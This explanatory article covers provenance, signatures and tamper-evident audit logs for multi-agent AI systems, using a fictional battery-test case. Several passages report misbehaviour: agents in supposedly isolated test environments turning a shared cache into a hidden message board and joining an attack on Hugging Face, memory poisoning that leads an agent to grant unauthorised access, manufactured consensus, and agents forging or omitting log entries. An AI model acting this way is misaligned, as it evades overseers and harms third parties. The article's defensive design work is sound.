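# Lasting evidence records for AI agents: provenance, versions, queries and tamper-evident logs

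## What an evidence record for AI agents is

An evidence record describes something that an agent or a person observed, claimed or did. Each record is stored under its own identifier, with the time and the sources. Together, these records let someone work out later why a software system acted as it did. Finance, health care and clinical research have long kept records for this purpose. Explaining an AI agent's actions is harder because the agent bases them on documents it fetched, messages it received and notes it wrote, and much of that material changes or disappears once the task is over.

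### Agents and multi-agent systems

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The surrounding program supplies a goal and tools, such as a web search, a database or a purchasing form. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model processes next. This loop repeats until the task ends. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2026) similar description of agentic AI, people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the system then acts over time with limited oversight, adapts to results and sometimes creates subagents for parts of the work.

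A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide a task among themselves. They exchange messages or read and write to a common store, called shared memory. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can pass through several agents before one of them acts on it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) lists "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents' autonomy and interconnectedness. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which CISA issued with partner agencies from four other countries, treats accountability as a separate category of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure.

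### The running example: a battery supplier's heat test

A fictional team of four agents must determine whether a battery supplier's cells pass a heat test. Agents A, B and C advise, and agent D decides. The central document is R, a laboratory's test report, which at first reports a pass.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | A reads R. |
| Before 5 March | B reads a news article that quotes R. C reads A's note on R in shared memory. |
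| 5 March | D approves the supplier. |
| 10 March | The laboratory corrects R: the cells had failed. |
| 12 March | The team reads the correction. |

The table shows that all three advisers depend on R. D may have had no way to see this on 5 March, because three favourable messages look much the same whether they come from three tests or one. There were also two days when the correction existed but the team had not read it.

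### Belief in the engineering sense

It is natural to say that D believed the cells were safe. In the engineering sense, a belief is a claim that an agent system stores, updates and uses to guide its actions. Using the word this way implies nothing about minds or experience. It covers only claims in a store that an engineer can inspect, not whatever the model's trained weights may encode.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, uses a test to define its class of agents. An agent belongs if it keeps its identity across sessions, holds durable state that it can change, and can use that state in later action. State that a system writes and never reads back is inert. By the same test, "the cells pass the heat test" is a belief of the team if the sentence is stored in shared memory or in D's task file and D's later steps can use it.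 If a model produced the sentence once and nothing stored it, it is not a belief in this sense, though it may well have affected the outcome.

Ding and colleagues point out that a stored summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more strongly. A's note could do this after 10 March, since a correction at the laboratory does not change the team's memory until a person or program records it there. Research has concentrated on filling and searching such memories. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, while 88 deal with auditing it and 27 with rolling it back. They call these counts scoping estimates, but they deliberately searched for work on governance, so their choice of search probably does not explain the imbalance.

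### Log, trace, provenance and audit log

People often use these words interchangeably, and the same run of the same agents can yield all of them.

A log is the simplest kind of record. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. A log of the battery case might have one line for A opening R on 2 March and another for D submitting the approval on 5 March, but it need not include any of R's text.

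A trace contains the recorded artifacts of an agent's run, such as prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, messages and outputs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also includes memory operations and, for teams of agents, delegation and messages between them. With a full trace, an investigator could read the version of R that A received and the exact words that reached D.

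Provenance is the history of an item, meaning the sources, steps and agents that produced it and how they are related. Wang and colleagues observe that structured logs preserve the order of events but often leave it implicit whether one item supported, contradicted or influenced another. Their own scheme never counts order in time as a relation. If a log shows that agent A opened item R and then wrote a note, A may have based the note on R or on something else.

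An audit log is a log kept as evidence for an examiner. NIST's glossary of security terms defines *audit log* in two ways, as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations, and as a record "providing documentary evidence of specific events". Under its *audit trail* entry, the record must also be enough for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its inception to its result. This standard is hard to meet for D's approval, because the sequence begins with a laboratory test and the team's own log begins, at best, when A fetched the file.

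An evidence record combines the event, the content that mattered and the links to its sources under one identifier, so that a later entry can refer to it.

Current practice covers these needs unevenly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI researchers from many countries, reports that agent infrastructure has converged most on attribution, through identity credentials for individual agents. Tools for monitoring agents as they run still work mainly within individual systems, although standards for the data that agents emit are emerging. Wang and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of observability and provenance systems and found no mention of signing or other protection that would reveal later changes to a trace. People can trust such a trace only as much as they trust the party that holds it, which is a problem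 when that party is also the one under examination.

### The W3C PROV model

Different systems need a shared vocabulary for provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted one called *PROV-DM* in April 2013. It applies to any subject and has three basic concepts.

In PROV, an entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. R, the news article, A's note and D's approval are all entities. An activity, such as A's review of R, occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. "Agent" is broader in PROV than in AI, because it covers the laboratory and a human buyer as well as agent A.

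One relation for each pair is enough to get started. The names are in the past tense, because provenance describes what has already happened.

- Entity and activity: A's note *wasGeneratedBy* A's review of R.
- Activity and agent: the review *wasAssociatedWith* A.
- Entity and agent: the note *wasAttributedTo* A.

A second relation between activities and entities, *used*, records inputs, as in "the review *used* R". Another relation, *actedOnBehalfOf*, links agents when one does work delegated by the other. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page at the request of a university department. The department's instruction may matter a good deal even if the student's identity does not, and the party that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. D's approval fits this pattern because D acted on behalf of the organisation that deployed it.

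An entity in PROV has "fixed aspects", so a change to one of them produces a new entity. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge as two entities, because the location is part of the description. Likewise, R as A read it on 2 March and R as corrected on 10 March are two entities. The corrected report is a *revision* of the original, and PROV defines revision as a special kind of derivation. If the record instead had a single entry called "R", whose contents changed on 10 March, A would appear to have read a report of failed cells.

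Derivation, written *wasDerivedFrom*, links an entity to another that it was made from. Using an entity is not enough to show derivation. If an artist mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas, the finished painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. Similarly, A may have opened R but copied the verdict from an email. PROV requires that one entity had some influence on the other but doesn't specify how to establish this. It also has no relation for support, where a source gives a reason to accept a claim rather than merely helping to cause it.

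PROV statements are also only assertions. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the model, two people can assert conflicting things about the same item and both statements are valid PROV. If B's operator records that the news article derives from R, and the newspaper records that the article derives from an interview, the format accepts both, and a reader needs outside evidence to decide between them.

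### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies several methods for computing one, including SHA-256, which turns a message of practically any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the message will, with very high probability, change the hash. It is also computationally infeasible to find a message that fits a given hash, or two different messages that share one. Suppose that A's system stores the hash of R on 2 March. In June an auditor receives a file described as the original R, computes its hash and compares the two. If they match, the file is identical to the one A's system hashed. A mismatch shows that the file is different but not how, so the auditor can't tell a reversed verdict from a stray space. A hash also doesn't identify an author or a date, or show that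 the contents are true. The original R would match even though the cells had failed. More seriously, someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can make them agree again, so the comparison is useful only if that person could not have changed the stored hash. Hash chains and Merkle trees combine many hashes to extend the check from single files to whole histories.

A digital signature links a record to a signer. The signer has a pair of mathematically related keys, a private one kept secret and a public one shared with others. In most schemes, the signer's software computes the hash of the message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. If the laboratory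 had signed R, B could have checked a copy of the report without having to trust the newspaper. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out conditions for this assurance. The private key must have stayed secret, because a thief's signatures would look exactly like the owner's. The checker also needs good reason to think that the public key belongs to the person named, usually through a certificate from a trusted authority. Without that, as NIST notes, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. Even a valid signature does not show that a statement is true. The laboratory could have signed the mistaken R in good faith, and the signature would still be valid today. For an AI agent, the key normally belongs to the program around the model, so a signature on A's note would show that A's installation issued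 it, but not whether the model had read R correctly.

The security of a signature also depends on its underlying mathematics, which matters for records meant to last. The algorithms in NIST's 2023 standard are not expected to withstand a large quantum computer, and in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to do so. The issue became more pressing in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public and reported that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Still, a reader in 2036 may have to decide whether to trust an entry signed in 2026, and will want to know which algorithm produced the signature.

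### The questions a record should answer

Ding and colleagues use the term "temporal accountability" for what a system with consequential memory owes the people who depend on it: a record of what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and a way to find and repair stored state that later proves to be contaminated. For the battery supplier, a person who was not there and has no particular reason to trust the team should be able to put these questions to the record:

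1. What did D believe about the cells on 5 March, and in what words did the system store it?
2. On what grounds? Which messages and documents had reached D by then, and where did each of them come from?
3. What changed after the laboratory's correction of 10 March, when did it change, and which notes and decisions had relied on the original R?
4. Is the record intact, or has someone added, altered or removed entries since?

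## Deciding which evidence must outlast the message

Most of what passes between agents is a transient signal, meaning a message, context entry or marker that influences agents and then disappears or is replaced. On 5 March, D has three favourable messages in its context window, the text that the model processes at each step. The window has limited space, so in a long task the surrounding program drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. A's note stays in shared memory only until an agent saves another under the same name. The messages themselves may last no longer than the run. By June, an investigator might find the approval but no record of what led to it.

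A durable record would remain available in its original wording. But agents produce a lot of text that nobody will need again, so someone has to decide which signals to record durably.

### What disappears with the signal

Suppose that only one sentence survives in shared memory: "The supplier's cells pass the heat test." A reader can't tell whether it came from the laboratory, a newspaper or a guess by A, whether B and C had grounds of their own, or whether A read R before or after the correction. When the team learns that R was wrong, a program can't find the sentence and withdraw it, because no link leads to it from R. Wang and colleagues point out that if a system stores a memory without its source, a later check can examine only the memory's surface content. They recommend storing raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories separately.

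In an experiment in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an agent's memory contained the false statement that a user called Alice had administrator clearance. When the memory stated this confidently, the agent granted unauthorised access in 81% of trials. The rate was the same whether the memory gave no source, attributed the statement to a user or cited a forged "system of record". When the memory recorded only that a user "thinks" so, the rate was zero. A summary that turns "the laboratory reports a pass" into "the cells pass" could therefore change what D does. The result also suggests that naming a source in the text is weak protection, so the source has to be something a program can look up and check.

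Systems also lose sources by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar lessons from past tasks. The merging step rebuilt each lesson's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of how many experiences supported the lesson. An early version also counted an experience twice whenever the language model repeated that experience's number during a merge. The developers now run an automatic test that compares total support before and after each merge.

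Repeated rewriting can also damage the content. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed a fixed set of useful experiences. On one benchmark, the memory's usefulness rose at first and then declined. The researchers attribute the decline to the condensing step because the experiences stayed the same. This is a good reason to keep the original of anything important, even when agents work from a summary.

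### Counting one report three times

The loss of independence is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose D starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the cells are safe. Suppose also that a favourable report is four times as likely if the cells are safe as if they are not. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by four for each independent report:

posterior odds = prior odds × 4ⁿ, where n is the number of independent reports.

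D may approve the supplier only if the probability is above 95%, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

| How D counts the three messages | Odds that the cells are safe | Probability | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one report | 4 to 1 | 80% | No |
| As two independent reports | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | No |
| As three independent reports | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | Yes |

The calculation in the last row is wrong because there was only one test, so the laboratory's mistake is in all three messages. It would be correct if three laboratories had each tested the cells and made their errors independently. The right answer is 80%, and D should have asked for another test.

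D could not have worked this out from the messages alone. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule that uses only the content of reports can be right both when one report copies another and when the two are independent, because the same words can require different conclusions in the two cases. For D, the right conclusion is 80% if the reports were copied and 98.5% if they were independent, so any fixed response to the three messages must be wrong by at least nine percentage points in one of the cases.

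Comparing the wording of reports can fail to reveal which ones are copies. Bara tested a method that grouped reports by the similarity of their stated reasons and then counted the groups. Rewording the reasons changed the average count by 1.4 groups, while changing the true number of underlying documents from one to four changed it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This was a deliberate stress test of a single method, and similar wording can still be a useful hint. But newspapers routinely paraphrase, so B's message would probably not look like a copy of A's.

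In another of Bara's experiments, a small language model read a synthetic memo about a fictional company and estimated its revenue, up to 32 times per memo. One method of combining the estimates treated them as independent and produced a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94% of cases with one estimate, but in only 26% with 32. A method that accounted for the shared memo never fell below 85%. The two methods did equally well when each of 16 estimates came from a different memo, so the first method's failure was due to the shared source rather than the number of estimates.

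### Partial dependence

Counting each source once would have given D the right answer, but it can discard evidence when a source's reports are only partly dependent. If the laboratory had tested three separate samples of cells, its three reports would share some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated oven, but each would still add some evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such reports add in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and dependence is the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports are worth 3 independent ones at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full dependence. If each report is right 80% of the time, which matches the strength assumed for R, the model puts D at about 90% for a correlation of 0.3 and 85% for 0.6, both too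 low for approval.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models can do this reasoning. They told the models how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Telling both models to count each source once made them less accurate whenever the dependence was less than complete. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, so it made nearly all of D's mistake even though it had been told about the dependence. When the researchers withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in fewer than half of the cases. Strong models can do the arithmetic, but they need someone to have kept a record of the reports' history.

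Provenance can show that three messages descend from R, but it can't show that two apparently separate reports have no common cause, because that cause may have gone unrecorded. One possible cause is the agents' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. In Bara's revenue experiment, repeated readings by one model had strongly correlated errors (about 0.72), which is why knowing about the shared memo did not fully correct the overconfidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) names shared document collections and tools as other possible links. Recording which model and which tool produced each message at least lets a later reader consider these explanations.

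### Manufactured consensus and cascades

The team in the battery case double-counts evidence by accident, but someone could also cause this deliberately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this manufactured consensus in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. Their example is an online auction in which a seller controls a group of agents that bid, comment and signal urgency. A genuine buyer sees many participants seeming to agree and concludes that the item is valuable, although none of them has supplied new evidence about it. A battery supplier could do the same by having ten accounts repeat R's verdict.

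A cascade can happen without any such plan. Agents treat one another's conclusions as premises, store them and pass them on, so an early error spreads and seems better supported each time it comes back. If a second purchasing team learned of D's approval and counted it as a fourth independent report, its odds would reach 256 to 1, or 99.6%, even though the only evidence would still be one faulty test.

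For both dangers, Li and colleagues rely on argument and on earlier research into false identities and human crowds. Their simulations cover two other scenarios, a chatbot that talks a user into a financial risk and a player who betrays a partner in the game Werewolf, and use assumed random processes instead of real agents. Their closest test to manufactured consensus used a single agent running GPT-4o mini, now an old model. Over four rounds, the agent received misleading updates, some of which appeared to have several sources but came from one. Without a gate to check each update before storing it, the agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe updates. With the gate, it accepted none, and all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved still got through. Removing two of the gate's checks, one for shared sources and one for the gradual build-up of small changes, brought the number of unsafe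 updates accepted back to 74. The researchers removed both checks together, so the result doesn't show how much the check for shared sources contributed. They also didn't test a group of agents forming a false consensus.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that drew on a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed the matter. Access to the originals was evidently not enough to prevent this. The researchers suggest that agents passing on a summary should record which fragments support the conclusion and which connections they added themselves, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support.

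### Coordination through shared traces

So far the signals have mostly been messages, which a team might at least think to log. Agents can also influence one another through traces they leave in a shared environment. In 1959 the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term *stigmergy* for the way termites build a nest without a plan. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes how a termite drops a pellet of mud carrying a chemical marker, which prompts the next termite to drop one nearby. Ants follow scent trails in a similar way.

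Language-model agents do something comparable without being told to cooperate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four agents. Each agent had a short arithmetic task and a store described to it as a place to save its own intermediate work. The agents were not told that others existed or that they shared the store. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838, and the answer was the product of the two sums. Neither agent had the other's number, so each could succeed only by finding the other's result in the store.

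Two researchers built the experiment separately, and each ran 50 groups per condition. When GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both submitted the correct answer in 49 groups in one version and 47 in the other. When each agent had a private store with an identical description, joint success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. The agents could not tell the two conditions apart, and they saved their results in every group in both conditions. This suggests they were keeping notes for themselves, and the study doesn't show that they meant to communicate.

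The original instructions told agents to check the workspace again before submitting. Without that clause, the number of groups in which one agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions. With the clause in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read one another's entries in every group that could be scored, while Claude Sonnet 5 and the three Gemini models rarely or never did, mostly because their agents seldom saved a result. Once a listing had shown an agent someone else's entry, a read followed in 493 of 501 groups. The tasks were artificial, and their wording supplied the names under which agents stored their results, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

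A shared store is therefore a communication channel, even if nobody designed it as one or records what passes through it. C learned about R from A's note in shared memory and never exchanged a message with A. A perfect log of the team's messages would show no contact between A and C, and an investigator reading it might conclude that C had reached its view independently.

Abrahamsson and colleagues' store also didn't record who wrote each entry. In the run described above, one of the agents with a separate task saved its answer, 52, under the name "eighth_term". Five seconds later, another agent saved 77 under the same name. When the first agent looked again, it found 77, decided this was wrong and submitted 52 anyway. It was right, but it could not have learned from the store that another agent had overwritten its value. The researchers recommend giving each agent a separate store unless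 sharing is intended, keeping agents' entries under distinct names when it is, and logging who wrote what.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared cache of software packages and used it as a message board. According to an investigation by the research organisation METR, about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

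### The case for letting signals expire

Ant colonies can adapt when food moves because their scent trails evaporate. Without evaporation, Paredes García explains, the earliest trails would dominate permanently. He contrasts this with blockchains, shared ledgers on which software agents post and claim work. An expired task still labelled "open" can go on attracting agents indefinitely, because somebody must pay a fee to change the label. He suggests deadlines, or rewards that shrink with time, so that old entries attract fewer agents. His paper offers analysis but no measurements. The battery case has the same problem, because A's favourable note is out of date after 10 March but can still mislead agents.

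Lasting records also cost money to store, protect and search, and they can expose people. Li and colleagues warn that a system that tracks how firmly a user holds a belief, or how easily the user could be swayed, threatens mental privacy, and they recommend keeping such data only briefly. Privacy law adds further duties. It is usually better to delete an agent's passing remark about a colleague's health.

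The objection about stale information is the easiest to answer, because a signal can stay in the record after it stops guiding agents. After the correction, A's note should no longer influence purchases, but an investigator still needs to see that D relied on it on 5 March. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) proposes, as future work, a similar system that would give old memories less weight instead of deleting them and leave "tombstones" to preserve a trail for auditors. Giving old information less weight doesn't address cost or privacy, which are reasons to keep less of it.

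### A rule for sorting signals

Four properties of a signal help to decide whether it needs a lasting record:

- **Consequence:** how much harm could follow if the signal is wrong and someone acts on it?
- **Reuse:** will other agents or later tasks build on it?
- **Reversibility:** can the team cheaply undo whatever the signal leads to?
- **Dispute:** is a supplier, customer, regulator or colleague likely to contest it?

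A workable rule is to keep a signal if it contributes to a consequential action that is hard to undo, if other agents will reuse it as a fact, or if someone is likely to dispute it. Other signals should expire on a set date. If a signal worth keeping contains personal details irrelevant to the decision, the record can omit them.

| Signal | Why it matters, or doesn't | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A's status message, "Opening the report now" | No decision depends on its wording | Let it expire |
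| R as A read it on 2 March | All three advisers depend on it, and the laboratory later changes it | Keep the exact version |
| A's note on R | C reuses it as a fact | Keep it, with a link to R |
| B's discarded search results | They affected nothing and B can search again | Let them expire |
| The three messages to D | They lead to an approval that is costly to reverse once an order goes out | Keep them, with their sources |
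| D's approval | The supplier or a customer may contest it | Keep it |

Nobody can apply the rule reliably on the day a signal appears. On 2 March, A's note was one of many, and it became important only when D acted three days later. A team can therefore hold all signals for a short period, longer than its decisions usually take. When an agent makes a consequential decision, the system moves everything that reached that agent into the lasting record, along with the sources behind it. The sources are essential because an auditor who read the three favourable messages years later without R would be likely to count them as three separate pieces of evidence, as D did.

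## Choosing what to record and where to capture it

A team that wants to keep evidence that A read R must decide what to record and which program should record it. The line "A read R on 2 March" doesn't identify the version of R, the software that fetched it or who asked for it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each agent action: intent, policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects, context provenance, code provenance and delegation provenance. The paper's prototype intercepts an agent's tool calls and records each one.

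### One record, field by field

Here is a record of A reading R in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The values are fictional, and each hash shows only its first characters.

```
{
  "record_id": "rec-0012",
  "time": "2026-03-02T09:14:07Z",
  "agent": "A",
  "recorder": "tool-gateway",
  "previous_record": "sha256:71d0...",
  "intent": {
    "tool": "fetch_document",
    "arguments": {"document": "R", "version": "latest"}
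  },
  "policy_evaluation": {
    "rule": "read-supplier-documents",
    "policy_version": "1.3",
    "verdict": "allow"
  },
  "human_approval": {"status": "not required"},
  "execution": {
    "command": "GET reports/R-v1.pdf",
    "server": "laboratory-documents"
  },
  "effects": {
    "status": "success",
    "returned_file": "sha256:4be1...",
    "stored_copy": "evidence/R-2026-03-02.pdf"
  },
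  "context_provenance": {
    "sources": [{"item": "task brief from D", "hash": "sha256:c83a..."}],
    "environment": "production"
  },
  "code_provenance": {
    "agent_program": "sha256:09f7...",
    "tool_wrapper": "sha256:e25c...",
    "packages": [],
    "model": "example-model-3",
    "prompt_template": "sha256:5a16..."
  },
  "delegation_provenance": {
    "requested_by": "D",
    "parent_event": "sha256:b94e...",
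    "scope": "read supplier documents"
  }
}
```

The first five lines identify the record and link it to the one before. The eight fields follow.

*Intent* is the action the model proposed, given as a tool name and arguments. *Execution* is the command that actually ran. The two can differ because the software between the model and the tool may alter a request. When A asked for the latest version of R, the software requested a particular file. If an agent had asked for the latest version on 11 March and received a stored copy of the old one, comparing the two fields would explain why it still found a pass.

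*Policy evaluation* records which automatic check examined the proposed action, its verdict (allow, deny or escalate) and the policy version in force. The version matters because the organisation may have changed the policy by the time anyone investigates.

*Human approval* covers who approved the action, when, and what text the approver saw. For real deployments, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Reading a file required no approval, and the record includes this fact because an empty field could also mean that the recorder had failed. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, cautions that a recorded approval doesn't establish that the approver understood all the consequences. If a manager had confirmed D's decision on 5 March, the recorded text would at least show whether the manager saw "three favourable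 reports" or "one laboratory test".

*Effects* are what changed or came back: a returned value, a change to stored data, an outside response or an error. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the agent's interpretation out of this field, so it would hold the hash of the returned file, and the interpretation "the cells pass" would go in the later record for A's note.

*Context provenance* lists the documents and earlier tool outputs that fed into the action, each with a hash, and says whether the action took place in a test environment or in production. R is not on this list because A had not yet read R when it made the request. R's hash appears under effects, and it should appear again under context provenance in the record of A's note, so that a program can connect the two records by matching the hashes. If the record of C's message to D lists the hash of A's note in the same way, the program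 can trace C's message back to R.

*Code provenance* consists of hashes of the agent's program, the wrapper around the tool and any added packages. The model and the prompt template in the example go beyond Bindschaedler and colleagues' list. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give a reason to include them. In their scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and generation settings were live that day, who approved the release and whether anyone authorised an emergency fix. They observe that companies often scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. Most of this information rarely changes, so a team can store it once and refer to it by hash.

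*Delegation provenance* identifies the agent that requested the work, links to the matching event in that agent's log and records how much authority the agent passed on. When the two agents belong to different organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues call for a signed token from the delegating side. Without one, the receiving organisation could record any authority it liked.

The example also includes a pointer to a stored copy of R, which is easy to leave out. The copy is needed because after 10 March the laboratory's server holds only the corrected report, and nobody can recover the original text from its hash.

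### Canonical serialization

To hash a record, a program must first turn its names and values into a sequence of bytes. This step is serialization, and two programs can do it differently without changing the meaning. These lines of JSON hold the same data:

```
{"verdict":"pass","samples":20}
{"samples": 20, "verdict": "pass"}
```

If an auditor's software loaded a record and saved it again with the field names in another order, the bytes would change and the hash would no longer match, so a genuine record would look like a forgery. Canonical serialization avoids this by allowing only one byte sequence for the same data.

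Ordinary JSON allows names in any order and with any spacing, and a program may write the number 20 as 20, 20.0 or 2e1. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, sorts the names, removes the spaces and sets one way to write each number. Both lines above become `{"samples":20,"verdict":"pass"}`, which takes 31 bytes.

Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR) stores similar data in a binary form. Ordinary CBOR also allows more than one encoding of a value. For example, the number 20 fits in one byte, but a program may validly use two or more. Deterministic CBOR requires the shortest form and a fixed order of names, and takes 23 bytes for the same data.

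Bindschaedler and colleagues chose deterministic CBOR because JSON has no fixed order of names, ambiguous numbers and variations in Unicode, the standard for representing text. This is a good argument against ordinary JSON but a weaker one against canonical JSON, which fixes the order of names and the format of numbers. Canonical JSON still has a problem with very large whole numbers, because it treats every number as a double-precision floating-point value, which is reliably exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recorder that gives times in nanoseconds since a fixed starting date. Counted from 1970, as is usual, the current time is about 1.8 quintillion nanoseconds, and double-precision values of that size are 256 nanoseconds apart. A canonical JSON record must therefore store the time as text to keep it exact, while CBOR can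 store it as an integer.

Neither canonical JSON nor deterministic CBOR solves the Unicode problem. The letter "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and both formats preserve whichever one they receive. A recorder can convert its own labels to one form before serializing them, but it should not convert quoted evidence such as the text of R, because that would change the evidence.

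JSON's advantage is that people can still read it in a text editor years later. Either format works if every program that writes or checks the records uses the same one and each record names the format.

### What the draft formats record

Several authors have proposed shared formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. These proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Each draft is valid for at most six months, and the IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress. One of them, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), states that it is intended to become a standard, but in March the IETF's listing for its first version showed no publication stream. The IETF's page for *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* contains a request for a session to discuss a proposed charter for work on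 agent auditing.

The drafts differ most in how much content they keep. Sharif requires twelve fields in every record, including the agent and its version, the type of action, its outcome and how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified. Records must contain hashes of inputs and outputs rather than the raw data, and anyone who needs the originals for debugging must keep them in a separate, access-controlled system. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead puts messages, tool inputs, tool outputs and reasoning in the record itself.

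Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, also stores inputs and outputs as text, but computes each entry's hash from only seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. Stone left the content out so that users can shorten or redact it without breaking the chain of hashes. This is a serious problem for the battery team, because someone could change "fail" to "pass" in a tool's stored output and every hash would still match. Stone's software also cuts outputs to 2,000 characters, which could remove a verdict on the last page of R.

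| | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | Hashes only | Full content | Text, outside the entry's hash |
| Model reasoning | Optional hash | Text or encrypted text, where available | No field of its own |
| Serialization | Canonical JSON | JSON and CBOR, with signatures on JSON for now | JSON with sorted names |
| Who writes the record | The agent at low trust levels; preferably a separate component at higher ones | A recording tool, which the record can name separately from the agent | Preferably a process isolated from the agent when the stakes are high |

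Sharif's draft protects R better than Stone's does, because every record of a tool's response must include the response's hash. It is less helpful for tracing where a claim came from, because its optional input hash covers the whole input to an action. If A's input contained R together with a task description, the hash of the combination would differ from the hash of R, and a program could not match them. The Flight Recorder's list of separate sources avoids this problem, and a team that adopts Sharif's format could add such a list to the details of each action.

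Sharif also requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, because a log written only afterwards can't show that a check came first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft calls for one record before any action that changes something outside the system and another once the outcome is known. D's approval would merit both records whatever its legal class. With only the first, a reader would know that the system had authorised the approval but not whether it went through.

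Another individual audit-architecture draft on the IETF's site says that agents can't be audited without links between intent, delegation, authorization and execution. The Flight Recorder has a place for all of these. Stone's hashed fields identify the tool and the time but leave out the arguments, the authorization and the agent that made the request.

### Where to capture events

A capture point is the place in the system where a program copies events into the record. Four are available for an agent.

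| Capture point | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's self-report | The agent's own account of what it did and why | Anything the agent forgets, misstates or hides |
| The agent framework, the software that runs the model and passes messages | Prompts, messages and the exact input to each agent | Actions by other programs that the agent starts |
| A tool gateway, which all tool calls are supposed to pass through | Requests, policy checks and results | Calls that go around it and messages that never reach it |
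| The operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made on that machine | What these events meant to the agent, and anything on other machines |

In a self-report, A could write that it had read R when it had copied the verdict from an email. This could be an honest mistake, since language models make errors about their own work. A hostile document could also instruct A to leave an action out of the log. Brömme notes that the agent under examination may also be the component that reports the action, and so treats its report as a claim that doesn't guarantee completeness.

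Hashes don't help if the agent controls the log, because, as Stone acknowledges, the agent could invent a sequence of actions and build a valid chain of hashes around it from the start. The agent should therefore have no permission to write to the log or use the key that signs it. In a draft by Hood (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own trail. The agent can still send a statement to the recorder, which stores it and labels it as the agent's own account.

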